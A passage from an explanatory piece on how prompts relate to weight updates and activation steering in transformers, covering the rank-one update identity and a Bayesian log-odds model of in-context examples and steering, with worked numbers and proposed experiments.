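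In a real transformer, the residual connection also carries Δ**a** past the MLP, so the full version of the result adds a vector as well as changing the matrix. Dherin and colleagues compare this vector to a steering vector. In a ten-layer transformer they trained to fit lines to data, the altered model without the prompt matched the original model with the prompt to about one part in a million.

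Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to designs such as Gemma and Llama. They gave Gemma 3 a prompt asking for a Martian weather forecast from an annoyed robot. Without the prompt, their altered model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original model did with it. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) is an independent extension, tested on the same kind of line-fitting task.

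### Why the identity cannot identify content

The weight change is only a way of describing the result. Dherin and colleagues explain that the computer never calculates it during an ordinary run, and that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. A prompt of random made-up words would produce a rank-one change, just as a refund policy would.

The formula depends on the prompt only through Δ**a**, the prompt's total effect. In the example above, a refund rule might contribute (0, 1) and a greeting (0, 0), or the rule might contribute (3, 1) and the greeting (−3, 0). The total is (0, 1) in both cases and Δ**W** is the same, so we can't tell from Δ**W** whether the greeting mattered.

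Deleting only the greeting gives a separate weight change for it, but the new information then comes from comparing runs with and without the greeting, which is an ordinary ablation. If the weight change were zero, deleting the greeting would have made no difference to that layer at that position. Even a large change would not show that the greeting affected the answer, because the difference might not carry through later layers.

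The identity doesn't show where in the network the prompt has its effect, either. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would reproduce the output, and that changing the last layer alone could in theory reproduce the entire prompt's effect.

This does not make prompting equivalent to training either, because Δ**W** depends on the current token and has to change with each token the model writes, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every later question. However, Dherin and colleagues found a fixed change that approximated a prompt's effect in a one-layer model. It worked better on new queries when they fitted it to more examples, up to 100.

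Rank-one changes can also store lasting knowledge, so the rank of the change doesn't explain the difference. When Slocum and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to rank-one updates, it implanted the facts weakly after one pass through the documents but strongly after ten.

Dherin and colleagues also ran experiments on line-fitting tasks, comparing the implicit weight changes with those from actually training the MLP on the same examples. The two reduced errors at similar rates and pointed in similar directions, which the identity does not guarantee. However, estimating a line from pairs of numbers is very unlike accepting that bakers use a different temperature.

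### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

A theory that could turn out to be wrong is more informative than an identity that always holds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose one based on Bayes' rule. They treat the model as weighing one hypothesis, such as that it should answer as a certain persona, against the alternative that it should not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence, called the prior odds, by a number that measures how strongly the evidence favors the hypothesis. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

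log-odds after the prompt = log prior odds + log evidence from the prompt

In their theory, examples in the prompt supply evidence. A steering vector changes the prior, because it pushes by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. This gives

log-odds = *sm* + *b* + γ*N*^(1 − α)

Here *N* is the number of examples and *m* is the multiple of the steering vector. The starting log-odds are *b*, while *s* and γ set how strongly steering and examples act. A positive α makes each further example count for less than the one before. The probability of answering as the persona is then

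probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

This produces an S-shaped curve, which changes slowly at either end and rapidly in the middle. Suppose that *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and that steering adds either 0 or 2 to the log-odds.

| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |

The same push is barely visible with no examples but changes the probability by 38 percentage points after 16. A small change to a prompt or a steering vector can therefore have a sudden, large effect when the model is near the middle of the curve. The theory also predicts where the persona becomes more likely than not, by setting the log-odds to zero:

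*N** = (−(*sm* + *b*) ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

In the example, this is 6² = 36 without steering and 4² = 16 with it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would make certain statements, and gave it up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. They estimated the four constants from the results at some steering strengths, then predicted the results at others. Across five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. The correlation between predicted and actual crossover points was 0.97.

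The equation has four adjustable constants and average behavior changed smoothly, so the high correlations are less surprising than they look. A stronger result is that the two effects add. If steering had increased the effect of each example, a single value of γ would not have fitted all the curves.

The labels are also uncertain because the equation adds the effects of steering and examples. Bigelow and colleagues have a reason for calling steering a shift in the prior and examples evidence, but the curves don't test it, since swapping the labels would give the same equation and the same fit.

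The pattern did not hold under strong steering. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini. The equation also describes averages over many questions better than it describes individual answers.

Like the weight-change identity, the equation doesn't show which content mattered, because every example supported the persona and *N* only counts them. The underlying theory predicts that examples that contradict the persona cancel those that support it. Mixing the two kinds would test whether the examples' content affects the model.

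### Whether belief depth fits the theory

Bigelow and colleagues did not study fine-tuning or false facts, but their equation may explain why counterarguments can overturn prompted facts. Fine-tuning would change *b*, whereas a prompt would only add evidence, so a good counterargument could cancel the prompt's effect and restore the original belief.

On this account, prompting and fine-tuning could appear to differ in kind when they differ only in strength. Suppose a prompted model gives the false answer 98 percent of the time and a fine-tuned one 99.99 percent. These rates are close, but their log-odds are 3.9 and 9.2. A counterargument that lowers each model's log-odds by 5 would leave the prompted model giving the false answer 25 percent of the time and the fine-tuned one still more than 98 percent of the time.

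To test this, researchers could fine-tune a model more lightly, until its log-odds on a direct question matched those of a prompted model, then give both the same counterargument. If only the total log-odds matter, they should fall equally in both models. If they fell further in the prompted model, it would probably be treating a fact differently because the source was in its context. Researchers could also test activation editing by steering a third model to the same starting log-odds.

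### Prediction and mechanism

Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a network would carry out the updating they describe. Their equation predicts behavior, and many mechanisms could produce the same curve. Attention heads might each add a small contribution for every example, much as Wang and colleagues found when they split function vectors into parts. Or the examples and the steering vector might act through separate pathways whose effects combine only at the output.

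In their theory, examples and steering both move the model's activations toward the same concept. To test this, researchers could repeat Shih and colleagues' swap test along the steering direction, using runs with few examples and runs with many. If the examples act through this direction, the swap should change the answers by about as much as the equation predicts. If the answers hardly changed, the shared equation would describe two different processes with similar effects.

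They expected steering vectors computed from prompts with several examples to represent the persona at least as well as vectors from single questions. But after they scaled both kinds to the same length, the vectors from several examples had a weaker effect, which is hard to explain if the direction is the same.
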